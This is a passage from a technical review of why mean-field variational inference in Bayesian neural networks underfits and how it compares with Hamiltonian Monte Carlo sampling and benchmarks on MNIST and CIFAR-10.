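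Depth may still help in practice. *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) tested small regression networks with one to six layers of 20 units. With mean-field inference and ReLU units, prediction error generally fell as depth increased, and the share of true values inside the error bars moved closer to the intended level. HMC did not improve in the same way. A mean-field network can thus make better predictions as it gets deeper without getting closer to the exact posterior.

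### Where a deep classifier departs from the theory

Odgers and colleagues give one reason their result might carry over to deep networks. In trained networks, the measured loss is sharply curved in a few directions of weight space and almost flat in the rest. This resembles the example with 1,000 weights and one informed direction, where the mean-field approximation inflates uncertainty on familiar inputs most.

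Other features of classifiers make the size of the effect hard to predict. In linear regression, an input adds the same precision whatever its label, but in a classifier with a sigmoid output, the precision it adds is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. This factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and only 0.0099 at p = 0.99. When a network already fits its training data with high confidence, those data add little further precision, so the exact posterior may be fairly wide in familiar directions, leaving less room for mean-field to overstate its width.

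The logit of a deep network is also not a weighted sum of the network's weights, so its distribution need not be symmetric, and averaging is then not guaranteed to preserve a binary label. For example, if three sampled networks give logits of 5, −1.5 and −1.5, the mean logit is 0.67, which is above zero and so corresponds to the first class, but the mean probability of that class is 0.45, so the averaged prediction is the second class.

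The theorem uses the exact posterior as its standard. This is reasonable in linear regression because Odgers and colleagues assume that the prior and the noise level are correct, but nobody knows the correct prior for the weights of a deep classifier. If the exact posterior is too confident, extra variance could bring the predicted probabilities closer to the true frequencies.

In linear regression, mean-field inference finds exactly the right mean, even when its variances are wrong. Training a deep network offers no such guarantee, because the noise in each weight affects the gradients of all the others and the KL penalty pulls the means towards zero while the network is still learning. The variational mean can therefore be a worse classifier than an ordinary network. The linear theory only describes averaging around the right mean, so it cannot explain this loss of accuracy.

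## Theory: why the fit to the data gets worse

When variational training gets the means of the weights wrong, the network usually underfits, missing patterns in its own training data that the same architecture could capture. Most proposed explanations concern the variational objective, whose best solution may fit the data poorly however long training runs. A separate explanation is that noisy gradients can leave training far from the best solution.

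### What a million weights cost

The KL penalty for one Gaussian weight is, as before, log(s/σ) + (σ² + μ²)/(2s²) − 1/2, where s is the standard deviation of the prior. With s = 1, μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.1, it is 2.303 + 0.130 − 0.5 = 1.93 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). For a million such weights, the penalty would be 1.93 million nats.

Even a perfect fit to the data cannot offset this penalty. On a training set the size of CIFAR-10, with 50,000 images in ten classes, uniform guessing gives a loss of 2.303 nats per image and a perfect fit gives a loss of zero. Learning the whole training set therefore improves the first term of the objective by 115,129 nats, about a seventeenth of the penalty, so most weights must stay close to the prior.

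Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues made this kind of argument rigorous in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (2022). The best weight distribution must score at least as well as the prior, which has no KL penalty, so its own KL penalty cannot exceed its gain in expected log-likelihood over the prior. They showed that for several common likelihoods this limit grows at most in proportion to the number of training examples and does not grow with the width of the network.

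The rough accounting leaves out, among other things, the KL term for uniform guessing. The output weights must stay near zero to produce uniform guesses, and holding 5,120 of them at zero with a standard deviation of 0.01 would add about 21,000 nats. The ceiling is therefore somewhat higher than 115,129.

The budget also need not be divided equally among the weights. About 60,000 of the million could use 1.93 nats each while the rest stayed at the prior. With an equal division, each weight would get 0.115 nats, enough for a mean of ±0.48 with the prior's full standard deviation of 1. A unit that sums many such weights can still be informative, even though each one is mostly noise. If it has 1,000 inputs of size 1 whose signs match those of the weights' means, the means contribute 480 to the sum, while the noise has a standard deviation of only 32.

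The penalty also depends on the prior's standard deviation s, because only the ratios μ/s and σ/s affect it. A weight with a mean of 0.025 and a standard deviation of 0.005 has a penalty of 4.80 nats when s = 1 but 1.93 when s = 0.05. Practitioners often scale the prior to the size of the preceding layer. The penalty therefore constrains the network, but this alone does not show that the network must fit the data badly.

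### Idle units and overpruning

A hidden unit that contributes nothing could keep all its weights at the prior, which would add nothing to the KL term. However, it would then pass random activations through a random output weight and add noise to every prediction. Holding the output weight close to zero suppresses this noise and adds little to the KL term. The incoming weights then have no effect on the fit and can return to the prior.

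Suppose a unit has 13 inputs, a bias and one output weight, and each of these 15 parameters adds 1.93 nats to the KL term, for a total of 29 nats. Silencing the unit with an output weight of mean zero and standard deviation 0.01 reduces the total to 4.1 nats. The unit is therefore worth keeping only if it improves the expected log-likelihood by about 25 nats, so training can silence a unit that would help an ordinary network.

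Trippe and Turner (2018), in *Overpruning in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, observed this in a regression network with one hidden layer of 50 tanh units, trained to predict Boston house prices. Training silenced 39 of the units. The variational objective improved throughout training, but the averaged predictions improved at first and then got worse on both the training and test data. The worse predictions on the training data mean that the network was underfitting rather than overfitting.

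They then checked whether poor optimisation was to blame. They drew a 50-unit network from the prior, used it to generate 5, 25 or 100 data points, and started mean-field training at the true weights with very little noise. Training still silenced many units, though fewer when there were more data. The sampled functions became a few steps, one for each remaining unit. With so few data, the exact posterior would be very uncertain about most output weights, not confident that they are zero. Since training started at the true weights and moved away from them, poor optimisation is an unlikely explanation.

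Silenced units still do some harm because their output weights are not exactly zero. Tomczak, Swaroop and colleagues (2021), in *Collapsed Variational Bounds for Bayesian Neural Networks*, trained a 50-unit ReLU network on 200 of the Boston examples and deleted hidden units one at a time, starting with those whose incoming weights were closest to the prior. Test NLL improved as they removed the silenced units, and only the last four units were modelling the data.

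If learned variances cause overpruning, fixing the variances should prevent it. Trippe and Turner compared fixed variances, learned variances and a more flexible Gaussian that allowed correlations within each layer on six small regression datasets. On the yacht dataset, the test log-likelihood (higher is better) was −0.70 with fixed variances, −1.00 with learned ones and −2.26 with correlations. On the other five datasets, fixed and learned variances gave similar results. The correlated version did worse than mean-field on nearly all of them, but its gradients were also noisier, which may explain part of the gap.

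The evidence from classification is stronger. On MNIST, using networks with two hidden layers of 400 units, Tomczak and colleagues found that fixing the variances instead of learning them lowered the error rate from 2.42% to 1.67% and the test NLL from 0.094 to 0.052. A more restricted set of distributions can therefore give better predictions, even though the larger set can always match it on the variational objective. Fixing the variances prevents pruning but also changes the total amount of noise, so pruning may not be the only cause of the difference.

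Pruning can be useful for compression. Blundell and colleagues deleted 98% of the weights of a trained MNIST network, and its error rose only from 1.24% to 1.39%. Trippe and Turner, however, regard such results as a symptom of the problem. The deletion shows that those weights did little in the trained network, but not whether a network that used them would have been more accurate.

### Weight noise and curvature

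Noise in the weights also changes which solutions score well. Let L be the total NLL on the training set and h_i its second derivative with respect to weight i, evaluated at the mean weights. A second-order Taylor expansion around the means has a slope term and a curvature term. Averaging over independent noise removes the slope term and all the products of different weights, which leaves

average loss ≈ L(mean weights) + ½ Σ σ_i² h_i

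The extra term is the curvature penalty. Suppose solution A has a training loss of 500 nats and curvatures that sum to 200,000, while B has a loss of 900 nats and curvatures that sum to 40,000. With σ = 0.1 for every weight, noise adds 1,000 nats to A's loss and 200 to B's. B has the lower average loss, 1,100 nats against 1,500, even though A fits the data better without noise.

Variational training can reduce this penalty by shrinking σ where the curvature is high, but then the KL penalty rises. With a prior standard deviation of 1, the best compromise for one weight is σ² = 1/(1 + h). The curvature and KL penalties then add up to

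½ log(1 + h) + μ²/2

A weight with h = 99 ends up with σ = 0.1 and a penalty of 2.3 nats plus μ²/2. Multiplying its curvature by about a hundred adds only another 2.3 nats, so the adjustment considerably weakens the preference for flat solutions but doesn't remove it.

The mean-field restriction makes the penalty for curvature larger than necessary. In the earlier example with 1,000 weights, the data added a precision of 99 along one direction and nothing in any other. A Gaussian with the right correlations would incur a penalty of ½ log 100 = 2.3 nats for being precise in that direction. With independent Gaussians, the curvature is 0.099 for each weight, and the total penalty is 1,000 × ½ log 1.099 = 47 nats.

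In linear regression, this extra loss does not shift the mean, because the curvature is the same at every setting of the weights. In a deep network, the curvature depends on the means, so training can reduce the extra loss by moving them. For example, shrinking an output weight reduces the curvature for all the weights that feed into its unit. Overpruning is the extreme case, though the noise is then too large for the Taylor approximation to be accurate.

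A worse fit to the training data does not necessarily lower test accuracy. A flat solution may fit accidental details of the training set less closely, and Trippe and Turner credit fixed weight noise with producing smoother functions that predicted better. Graves's speech network also became more accurate with learned weight noise. The curvature penalty can therefore raise or lower test accuracy, depending on how much of the lost fit reflected patterns that also hold in new data.

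### The limit of very wide networks

The strongest theoretical result about underfitting is from Coker and colleagues. They proved that, as certain networks get wider, the predictions of the best mean-field distribution converge to those of the prior, as if there had been no training data. The exact posterior's predictions still reflect the data at any width.

The theorem covers fully connected networks of any depth, trained on a fixed dataset. It assumes Gaussian label noise of constant variance, so it applies to regression. Each weight has a Gaussian prior with variance 1, and each layer after the first divides its weighted sum by the square root of its width, M, which has the same effect as narrowing the prior in wider layers. The activation function must have a bounded slope and be odd, meaning that reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the output. Tanh meets both conditions,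 and a more general version of the theorem allows an odd function plus a constant, which includes the sigmoid.

For one hidden layer, the argument runs as follows.

1. The weights are independent, so the average output equals the mean output weights multiplied by the mean activations, summed and divided by √M.
2. With an odd activation function, noise centred on zero produces activations that average to zero. The mean activations can therefore be large only if the incoming weights and biases have large means.
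3. The KL penalty includes half the sum of the squared means, so a ceiling on the penalty limits both sets of means.
4. The average output is therefore at most a constant times KL/√M. The ceiling on KL does not grow with M, so the average output shrinks to zero, its value under the prior.

The variance of the output also returns to its prior value, though the argument is longer. With Gaussian noise, the expected log-likelihood depends only on the mean and variance of the output. Once both have returned to the prior's values, no improvement in fit remains to offset a KL penalty, so the penalty goes to zero and the whole predictive distribution converges to the prior's.

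For classification with a logistic likelihood, as in a two-class problem, Coker and colleagues proved only that the mean and variance of the network's output converge to the prior's. They conjectured that the full distribution does too. A mean logit close to zero can still give the right label if it has the right sign. Suppose the mean logit is 0.1 and its standard deviation across sampled networks is 1. An average over ten samples then gives the right label about 62% of the time, compared with 99.9% for an average over a thousand. Shrinking logits can therefore lower measured accuracy partly because a benchmark uses too few samples.

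The theorem does not hold for ReLU, the most common activation function, which is not odd. Under the prior, the average activation of a ReLU unit depends on the input, so a wide network can produce a useful function by shifting every output weight by 1/√M. The KL penalty for this shift is half a nat at any width. Coker and colleagues used this shift to construct a dataset on which the best mean-field prediction does not converge to the prior as width grows. But on the ordinary datasets they tried, wider ReLU networks tended to fit worse, sometimes without getting closer to the prior.

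The formal bounds are much too loose for practical networks. For one hidden layer, a typical input and a KL penalty of 115,129 nats, the bound guarantees a mean output below 0.1 only if the layer has more than a trillion units. In experiments, the mean output approached the prior's at far smaller widths. With two training points labelled −1 and +1, networks wider than about 1,000 units had a mean within roughly 0.01 of the prior's. On two real regression datasets, the error of tanh networks rose steadily with width.

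This is consistent with the proof by Foong, Burt and colleagues that deep mean-field networks can represent almost any mean and variance, because the objective need not favour such solutions. In related work, *Variational Inference of overparameterized Bayesian Neural Networks*, Huix, Durmus and colleagues (2022) concluded that the fit and the KL penalty stay in balance in very wide two-layer networks only if one rescales the penalty according to the ratio of observations to neurons.

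### Symmetries that a single Gaussian cannot follow

*On the detrimental effect of invariances in the likelihood for variational inference* (Kurle, Herbrich and colleagues, 2022) attributes the underfitting to the many weight settings that give the same predictions. In a linear model that depends only on the sum of its weights, raising one weight and lowering another by the same amount doesn't change the fit. Independent Gaussians cannot spread across these equivalent settings while keeping the sum precise, as in the earlier two-weight example.

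Kurle and colleagues constructed a second distribution by averaging a mean-field likelihood approximation over all such shifts. With the same parameters, it fits the training data exactly as well as the mean-field version but has a smaller KL penalty. They call the difference between the two penalties the invariance gap. In the 1,000-weight example, the gap between independent Gaussians and the exact posterior is 47 minus 2.3, or about 45 nats. The gap disappears if the distribution over the weights returns to the prior, so the ordinary objective rewards moving toward it. In their linear model, the mean-field variances did return to the prior's as the number of weights grew and the prior over functions was held fixed.

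It is less clear how much of this carries over to trained networks. Some shifts in a unit's incoming weights don't change its response to one example, but they usually change its response to others. With enough varied examples, there may be no shift that preserves every response exactly. Kurle and colleagues ran no experiments with neural networks and had no efficient way to compute the gap for them.

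Reordering hidden units produces copies of a solution whatever the data, and a layer of M units has M! orderings. If the copies are far apart, the penalty for fitting a Gaussian around one and missing the others is at most log(M!) nats. For 400 units, this is about 2,000 nats. A first layer of that size on MNIST has 313,600 weights, so the penalty is only about 0.006 nats per weight, far below the penalties discussed earlier.

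The greater danger is that a Gaussian settles between copies. The workshop paper *On Symmetries in Variational Bayesian Neural Nets* (Kurle, Januschowski and colleagues, 2021) argued that permutations bias a single Gaussian towards identical weights, such as weights all centred on zero. *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries* (Gelberg, van der Ouderaa and colleagues, 2024) tested a simple version by fitting one Gaussian to an equal mixture of two Gaussians. When the peaks were less than about five standard deviations apart, the fitted Gaussian ended up midway between them, even though it had started on one.

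Another experiment used a network with two weights, ReLU(w₁x) + ReLU(w₂x), trained to reproduce a multiple of |x|. The solutions for (w₁, w₂) are (α, −α) and (−α, α). Midway between them, both weights are zero, so the network always outputs zero. Mean-field training settled between the two solutions and fitted poorly.

Gelberg and colleagues measured the effect on a classifier by computing the KL penalty for a mixture over all permutations of the hidden units. This change leaves the predictions of any given weight distribution the same, so the comparison isolates the effect of the symmetry well. Accuracy on MNIST with one hidden layer rose from 88.38% to 88.41% with 5 units and from 95.43% to 95.55% with 30 units.

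On present evidence, permutations look like a minor cause of underfitting. A gain of 0.12 points is small compared with the 0.75 points that Tomczak and colleagues gained by fixing the variances, although the networks differ. Gelberg and colleagues expect the problem to grow with width, and proved that the relative distance between a solution and its nearest copy eventually shrinks as the network widens. But their bound on this distance is proportional to the number of inputs plus outputs and falls only with the logarithm of the width, so it is nearly uninformative for images with 784 pixels. Their estimate of the corrected penalty also gets noisier in larger networks, so the method is hard to test there.

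### Noisy gradients

The problems so far would remain with a perfect optimiser. Actual training uses random draws of the weights, and the resulting gradient noise can slow progress or force a lower learning rate. When all examples in a minibatch share one draw, a bigger batch helps less than it should. If the gradient from one example has variance V and the gradients from two different examples have covariance C, the average over B examples has variance

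V/B + (1 − 1/B) C

With V = 1, C = 0.2 and B = 128, the variance is 0.206. If the examples were uncorrelated, it would be 0.008, about 26 times smaller.

Drawing separate weights for every example would remove the correlation but take far too much computation. *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick* (Kingma, Salimans and Welling, 2015) introduced the local reparameterisation trick, which avoids drawing weights. A unit first computes a weighted sum of its inputs, Σ x_i w_i. If the weights are independent Gaussians, this sum is also Gaussian, with mean Σ x_i μ_i and variance Σ x_i² σ_i², so we can draw it directly and separately for each example. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs and a batch of 128, this takes 128,000 random numbers instead of 128 million. The objective stays the same because the distribution of outputs for each example is unchanged.

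The trick suits fully connected layers. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at many positions in an image, so its outputs share noise, and drawing each output independently would no longer correspond to a single setting of the weights. Flipout (Wen, Vicol and colleagues, 2018) works for convolutional layers too. To keep computation low, it randomly flips the signs of each example's inputs, multiplies them by the shared noise matrix, randomly flips the signs of the results, and adds them to the output computed from the mean weights. The method requires noise that is independent across weights and symmetric around zero. Wen and colleagues found that the gradient variance fell in inverse proportion to batch size, which is the ideal, in fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks.

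Less gradient noise does not guarantee a better classifier. In the MNIST comparison by Tomczak and colleagues, mean-field training had an error rate of 2.42% with local reparameterisation and 2.48% with ordinary Bayes by Backprop, a difference well within the variation between runs. Gradient noise apparently did not limit accuracy in that network. Larger models may be different, since Bayes by Backprop often fails to converge on them.

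### Telling a bad optimum from a missed one

The value of the variational objective helps to distinguish poor optimisation from a poor objective. If a better optimiser raises the objective and the predictions improve, the earlier training had not optimised the objective well enough. If the objective rises and the predictions get worse, as in Trippe and Turner's run on the Boston data, the problem is the objective itself. Starting from a good solution gives a similar check. If training then moves away from that solution while improving the objective, the problem is not just a failure to find it.

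Even in principle, a better objective value need not lead to better predictions. Wei and Lau (2023), in *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities*, explain why, using a theory of models in which many parameter settings give the same function. For the exact posterior, the same coefficient determines both how the evidence changes with the number of examples and how quickly the prediction error falls. A variational approximation generally has two different coefficients, so it can come close to the best possible objective and still predict badly. For linear networks, earlier work had found both favourable and unfavourable cases, depending on network size and the function to learn. Which case is typical of deep classifiers is an open question.

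Each explanation nevertheless makes predictions that experiments can check.

| Proposed cause | What should happen if it matters |
|---|---|
| Cost of the KL penalty | The fit improves with more data per weight or a lighter penalty |
| Overpruning | Preventing units from going idle improves the fit, and deleting idle units improves NLL |
| Curvature penalty | The variational mean fits the training data less well than an ordinary network |
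| Convergence to the prior in wide networks | With a fixed dataset, wider networks fit worse, most reliably with odd activations |
| Permutation symmetry | Correcting the KL penalty for permutations raises accuracy |
| Gradient noise | Less noise per step raises the objective and improves the fit |

Some of these tests cannot distinguish between causes. For instance, a lighter KL penalty lets weight distributions become narrower, which reduces the curvature penalty and removes some of the excess predictive variance. It also reduces the penalty for keeping units active. If accuracy rises, the objective was probably the problem, but any of these effects could explain the improvement.

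Comparing the variational mean's accuracy on the training set with that of predictions averaged over a few weight samples narrows down the cause of the worse fit. If the mean is accurate and the average is not, the noise in the sampled weights is causing the errors. If both are less accurate than an ordinary network of the same size, training has found poor means, and drawing more samples is unlikely to recover the lost accuracy.

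## Comparison with near-exact posterior sampling

Comparing mean-field predictions with those from samples of the true posterior, for the same network, prior and data, can distinguish two causes of low accuracy. If averaging over the true posterior gives accurate predictions and mean-field inference does not, the approximation is the cause. If both predict badly, the cause is the network or the prior. Mean-field inference can also predict better than the true posterior, which would mean that its errors offset those of the prior.

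### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) is the slow sampler that Foong and colleagues used as a reference. As *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for radio galaxy classification* (2024) explains, it treats a setting of the weights as the position of a particle whose potential energy is minus the log of the posterior probability, so more plausible settings have lower potential energy. Each round gives the particle a random momentum and simulates its path in many small steps, using the gradient to update its momentum. The end of the path is the proposed next sample. An exact simulation would conserve the total energy, but small errors build up. If a proposal raises the total energy by ΔE, the algorithm accepts it with probability exp(−ΔE) and otherwise keeps the old weights. For example, a rise of 0.1 gives a 90% chance of acceptance. With this correction, a long enough chain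 of samples follows the true posterior, whatever its shape.

HMC needs a very large amount of computation because each small step uses the gradient over the whole training set. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, used 512 TPUs (Google's machine-learning chips) and more than 60 million passes through the training data, compared with the few hundred that ordinary training usually takes. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, calls such runs a gold-standard reference and notes that approximations requiring less computation often differ substantially from them.

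### Accuracy on CIFAR-10

The main network was ResNet-20, a convolutional image classifier with 20 layers, and the image datasets were CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues had to make two changes to the usual training recipe, one of which was to replace batch normalisation with filter response normalisation. Batch normalisation rescales each unit's outputs using their average and spread over the current minibatch, so the prediction for one image depends on the other images in the batch. The likelihood requires a separate probability for each label, which filter response normalisation allows because it uses only the image itself.

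They also left out data augmentation, which randomly flips and shifts training images so that the network rarely sees exactly the same one twice. Altered copies of an image are not independent observations, so counting each copy as new data would make the posterior much too narrow. Drawing new copies at every step would also keep changing the posterior during sampling.

| Method | Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Gain over single network |
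|---|---|---|
| Single network | 83.44% | – |
| Mean-field inference | 86.45% | 3.01 points |
| Deep ensemble | 88.49% | 5.05 points |
| HMC | 89.64% | 6.20 points |

HMC was the most accurate method, so this network and prior allow better predictions than mean-field inference produced. By the logic above, the mean-field approximation accounts for its 3.2-point shortfall relative to HMC. Mean-field inference still beat the single network, by about half as much as HMC did. The paper shows each method's NLL and ECE only in a graph, so accuracy is the more reliable basis for comparison.

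A lucky choice of prior probably doesn't explain these results. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues found that the prior's scale had little effect on HMC's performance, which was similar for Gaussian, mixture-of-Gaussians and logistic priors. They also found little evidence that a cold posterior predicts better, and attributed earlier reports of that effect largely to data augmentation.

The single network is an unusually weak baseline because it was trained without data augmentation. This makes it easier for the network to overfit to accidental details of the 50,000 training images, which weight noise and predictive averaging both counteract. ResNet-20 networks trained with augmentation and batch normalisation usually exceed 90% accuracy, which is more than HMC achieved here.

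Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?*, found the opposite order with a much larger network, Wide ResNet-28-10. They used a benchmark implementation whose developers had tuned both ordinary and mean-field training. They also trained networks with weight distributions in only some layers, but did not tune these. Predictions averaged five weight samples.

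| Layers with random weights | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 NLL | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary network) | 95.61% | 0.187 | 79.33% | 0.862 |
| All (mean-field) | 94.69% | 0.214 | 77.68% | 0.944 |
| Input layer | 95.70% | 0.187 | 79.49% | 0.861 |
| Output layer | 95.60% | 0.189 | 78.92% | 0.933 |
| Output layer and last block | 95.59% | 0.168 | 79.00% | 0.834 |

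Full mean-field inference was worse than the ordinary network on both accuracy and NLL. The two experiments differ in architecture, tuning and training recipe, so augmentation may not explain the whole reversal. Still, the mean-field network's 3-point advantage on CIFAR-10 depends on how good the ordinary network is.

The partly random networks show that Gaussian weight noise need not reduce accuracy much. With noise only in the output layer and last block, accuracy was within 0.4 points of the ordinary network's and NLL was better on both datasets. The drop in accuracy appeared when every layer was random. This fits the theories in which noise and KL penalties accumulate across the weights, though it doesn't distinguish between those theories.

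### Which approximation comes closest to the sampler

Two methods can have similar accuracy and still make different predictions. HMC misclassified about 10% of the CIFAR-10 test images and the deep ensemble about 12%, so they could have disagreed on about 1% to 22% of the images. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues therefore measured agreement, the share of images on which a method predicts the same class as HMC. They also measured total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of class probabilities. If one method gives two classes probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the total variation is 0.2.

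Deep ensembles came closer to HMC's predictions than mean-field inference did, probably because they cover several separate solutions. They did so even though mean-field inference is designed to approximate the Bayesian prediction and researchers often describe deep ensembles as a non-Bayesian alternative. Deep ensembles were about as close to HMC as stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a sampler that takes little compute and adds noise to ordinary minibatch updates.

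*Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles* (Balabanov, Mehlig and Linander, 2022) compared more kinds of ensemble with the published HMC results for the same architecture. It treated an ensemble of K networks as variational inference with K very narrow peaks instead of one Gaussian. Adding dropout to each member during training and prediction brought the ensemble closer to HMC in accuracy, NLL, calibration and agreement. Variational inference can therefore get closer to the posterior with a different family of distributions, which suggests that much of the mean-field gap comes from using a single Gaussian with independent weights.

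Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, give an example that helps explain how treating weights as independent can do so much damage. Take a linear network with one input x and M hidden units. Each unit multiplies x by an incoming weight and then by an outgoing weight, and the network sums the results. Suppose the data fix the sum of the M weight products at β, so that the network outputs βx. Many combinations of weights give this sum. Flipping the signs of both weights in a unit changes nothing, so every weight has a posterior mean of zero. As M grows, each weight's posterior variance approaches its prior variance.

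Each weight's marginal distribution under this posterior is almost the same as its prior. Everything learned from the data is in the covariance between each unit's two weights, which is β/M. With β = 1, M = 1,000 and a prior variance of 1, the correlation in each pair is about 0.001, but the thousand covariances add up to 1. If the weights were independent with the same means and variances, these covariances would be zero, and so would the average output for every x. Mean-field training can avoid this by giving the weights nonzero means, but that raises the KL penalty.

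### Why exact averaging can fail under distribution shift

HMC can become less accurate than a single network when the test images change. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) reports that HMC with the ResNet-20 correctly classified 44% of heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 images, compared with 69% for a single network. On ordinary test images, HMC was more accurate by over 5 percentage points. The single network used the MAP solution, the most probable weight setting under the posterior. Finding this solution amounts to ordinary training with a penalty on large weights.

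The cause is easiest to see in MNIST, where some pixels near the border are black (zero) in every training image. A first-layer weight attached to such a pixel always multiplies zero, so the data provide no information about it and its posterior equals its prior. MAP training sets this weight to zero because it penalizes large weights, whereas HMC correctly draws it at random from the prior. The random weight harms predictions only when a test image isn't black at that pixel.

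Suppose noise changes 100 border pixels by 0.5 each and the prior standard deviation of each weight is 0.3. The resulting shift in a first-layer unit's input then has a standard deviation of 0.3 × 0.5 × √100 = 1.5 across the sampled networks. The noise doesn't affect the MAP network. The random shifts would cancel in the average prediction of a model that is linear in its weights, but in a ReLU network, a unit whose input was zero now has an average output of about 0.6.

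Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues proved that the same thing happens whenever some weighted sum of the inputs is constant across the training set. For convolutional layers, the condition applies to the small image patches that the filters process. To test the theory on MNIST, they added noise along the 50 directions in which the training images vary least. This badly reduced HMC's accuracy but barely affected MAP's. Noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation affected both about equally.

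Smaller networks had the same weakness. For a convolutional network trained on MNIST, HMC with a heavy-tailed Laplace prior was no more accurate than random guessing on brightened and foggy digits, while a deep ensemble stayed above 90%. On photographs of house numbers, every HMC variant was almost 20 points less accurate than MAP. HMC was most competitive on rotated, scaled, sheared and shifted digits, which tend to preserve the linear relationships in the training data. Variational inference did well in Ovadia and colleagues' MNIST test, but that test used rotated and shifted digits and so largely avoided this problem.

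Mean-field inference often does well under shift, as Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues acknowledge. An ensemble of MAP solutions is robust because each member sets the uninformed weights to zero. Mean-field's robustness is harder to explain, because the variational objective also favours leaving a dead pixel's weight at the prior, so a fully converged network should be vulnerable to noise there too. But training often starts with small variances and may stop before they grow to match the prior's. When the constant quantity combines several pixels, assuming independent weights can also make the distribution too narrow in the uninformed direction. In the earlier two-weight example, mean-field inference gave a variance of 0.0198 in that direction instead of 1. Mean-field inference may therefore be robust partly because it approximates the posterior badly.

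Changing the prior helps, so the standard Gaussian prior is at least part of the problem. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues proposed a prior that gives first-layer weights little variance in directions where the training inputs hardly vary. With this prior, HMC was competitive with deep ensembles on shifted data, but it still did worse than MAP on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast.

### Better error bars from the cheaper method

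In small regression networks, HMC has produced worse error bars than mean-field inference even without a shift. Sheinkman and Wade (2025) fitted networks to 500 noisy observations of the curve sin(10x)x² in *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks*, an earlier version of *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification*. With one hidden layer of 20 to 2,000 units, HMC had lower prediction error than mean-field inference at every width, with both ReLU and sigmoid units. But its error bars for the curve were too narrow and contained the true values less often than the mean-field ones did.

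In the widest sigmoid networks, those with 1,000 or more units, mean-field predictions reverted to the prior, as Coker and colleagues' theorem predicts. HMC fitted the data with the same networks and priors, so the fault lay in the mean-field approximation.

HMC's accuracy advantage often nearly disappeared in deeper ReLU networks, because only the mean-field networks improved with more layers. Sheinkman and Wade also trained on the middle of the input range and tested mostly on one end. HMC with ReLU units usually had the lower error there too, but its error bars contained almost none of the true values. A single HMC run on the 20-unit ReLU network took as long as 35 mean-field runs. Ensembles of mean-field runs were about as accurate as HMC and took much less computation.

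These results do not show that the exact posterior is overconfident. Sheinkman and Wade suspect that their chains failed to move between separate peaks of the posterior, which would make the error bars too narrow. Their prior for the noise level was also concentrated near zero, far below the noise they added to the data, and this could make even an exact posterior too confident. The results also come from one curve with one input, so they are weak evidence about image classifiers.

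### Whether the long chains explored the posterior

The CIFAR-10 chains may also have missed part of the posterior. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues ran three chains and concluded that one long chain represents the posterior about as well as several shorter ones. Sharma and colleagues checked the released samples and found that all three chains predicted the same class on 90% of the ordinary test images, but on fewer than 60% under some corruptions.

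Some disagreement between chains is inevitable with a limited number of samples. To estimate how much, Sharma and colleagues made artificial chains by repeatedly resampling the first one. These agreed on more than 94% of images in every test set, including the corrupted ones. The real chains therefore differed far more than random variation within one chain would suggest, and further chains would probably have produced new predictions. Successive HMC samples resemble each other, so resampling may understate the variation between independent chains, although strong resemblance is also a sign of slow exploration.

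Poor exploration probably matters less for the main accuracy result than for the results under shift. The chains agreed much better on ordinary images, and averaging over more varied networks would more likely raise HMC's accuracy than lower it, which would widen its lead over mean-field inference. Under corruption, a few chains may approximate the exact average poorly. The failure on dead pixels is better established, because it follows from a proof and from direct tests of the weights.

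Sharma and colleagues also ran eight HMC chains on small networks for UCI regression problems, where sampling is easier. They first trained an ordinary network, then sampled only its largest weights and kept the rest fixed. On random test sets, sampling more weights improved predictions up to a point and then made little difference. When the test set came from a gap in the middle of the training data, sampling more weights helped at first and then made predictions worse, so the full posterior under a standard prior was not the best predictor there, even with good sampling.

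For a small image classifier trained without augmentation, the HMC comparison is good evidence that the mean-field approximation is less accurate than the true posterior could be. The comparison cannot show which feature of the approximation is responsible, because HMC restores the correlations, the separate peaks and the correct means all at once. It also cannot show whether variational training must be less accurate than ordinary training under the usual recipe, which includes augmentation. With augmentation, researchers would have to agree on a likelihood before they could say which posterior to sample.

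## Benchmarks of accuracy and calibration

Near-exact sampling is practical only for small networks and unusual training procedures. Benchmarks compare variational training with other practical methods under conditions closer to ordinary use. They can show which method did better, but it is often hard to tell why because the methods differ in several ways at once.

### Prior and width on MNIST

Blundell and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers on 50,000 MNIST digits and used another 10,000 to choose settings such as the learning rate. The table gives the error rates on the 10,000 test digits.

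| Training method | 400 units per layer | 800 units | 1,200 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) | 1.83% | 1.84% | 1.88% |
| SGD with dropout | 1.51% | 1.33% | 1.36% |
| Bayes by Backprop, Gaussian prior | 1.82% | 1.99% | 2.04% |
| Bayes by Backprop, scale-mixture prior | 1.36% | 1.34% | 1.32% |

With a Gaussian prior, Bayes by Backprop was no more accurate than plain SGD, and its error rose from 1.82% to 2.04% as the network widened. This increase is only 22 extra mistakes, and the choice of test digits alone gives each error rate a standard error of about 0.14 percentage points, so the trend is suggestive at best. The gap between the two priors is much larger, at 0.72 points in the widest network.

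The increase in error with width is consistent with the KL penalty causing the network to underfit. But plain SGD also got slightly worse with width, and Blundell and colleagues did not report training errors, which would help distinguish underfitting from overfitting.

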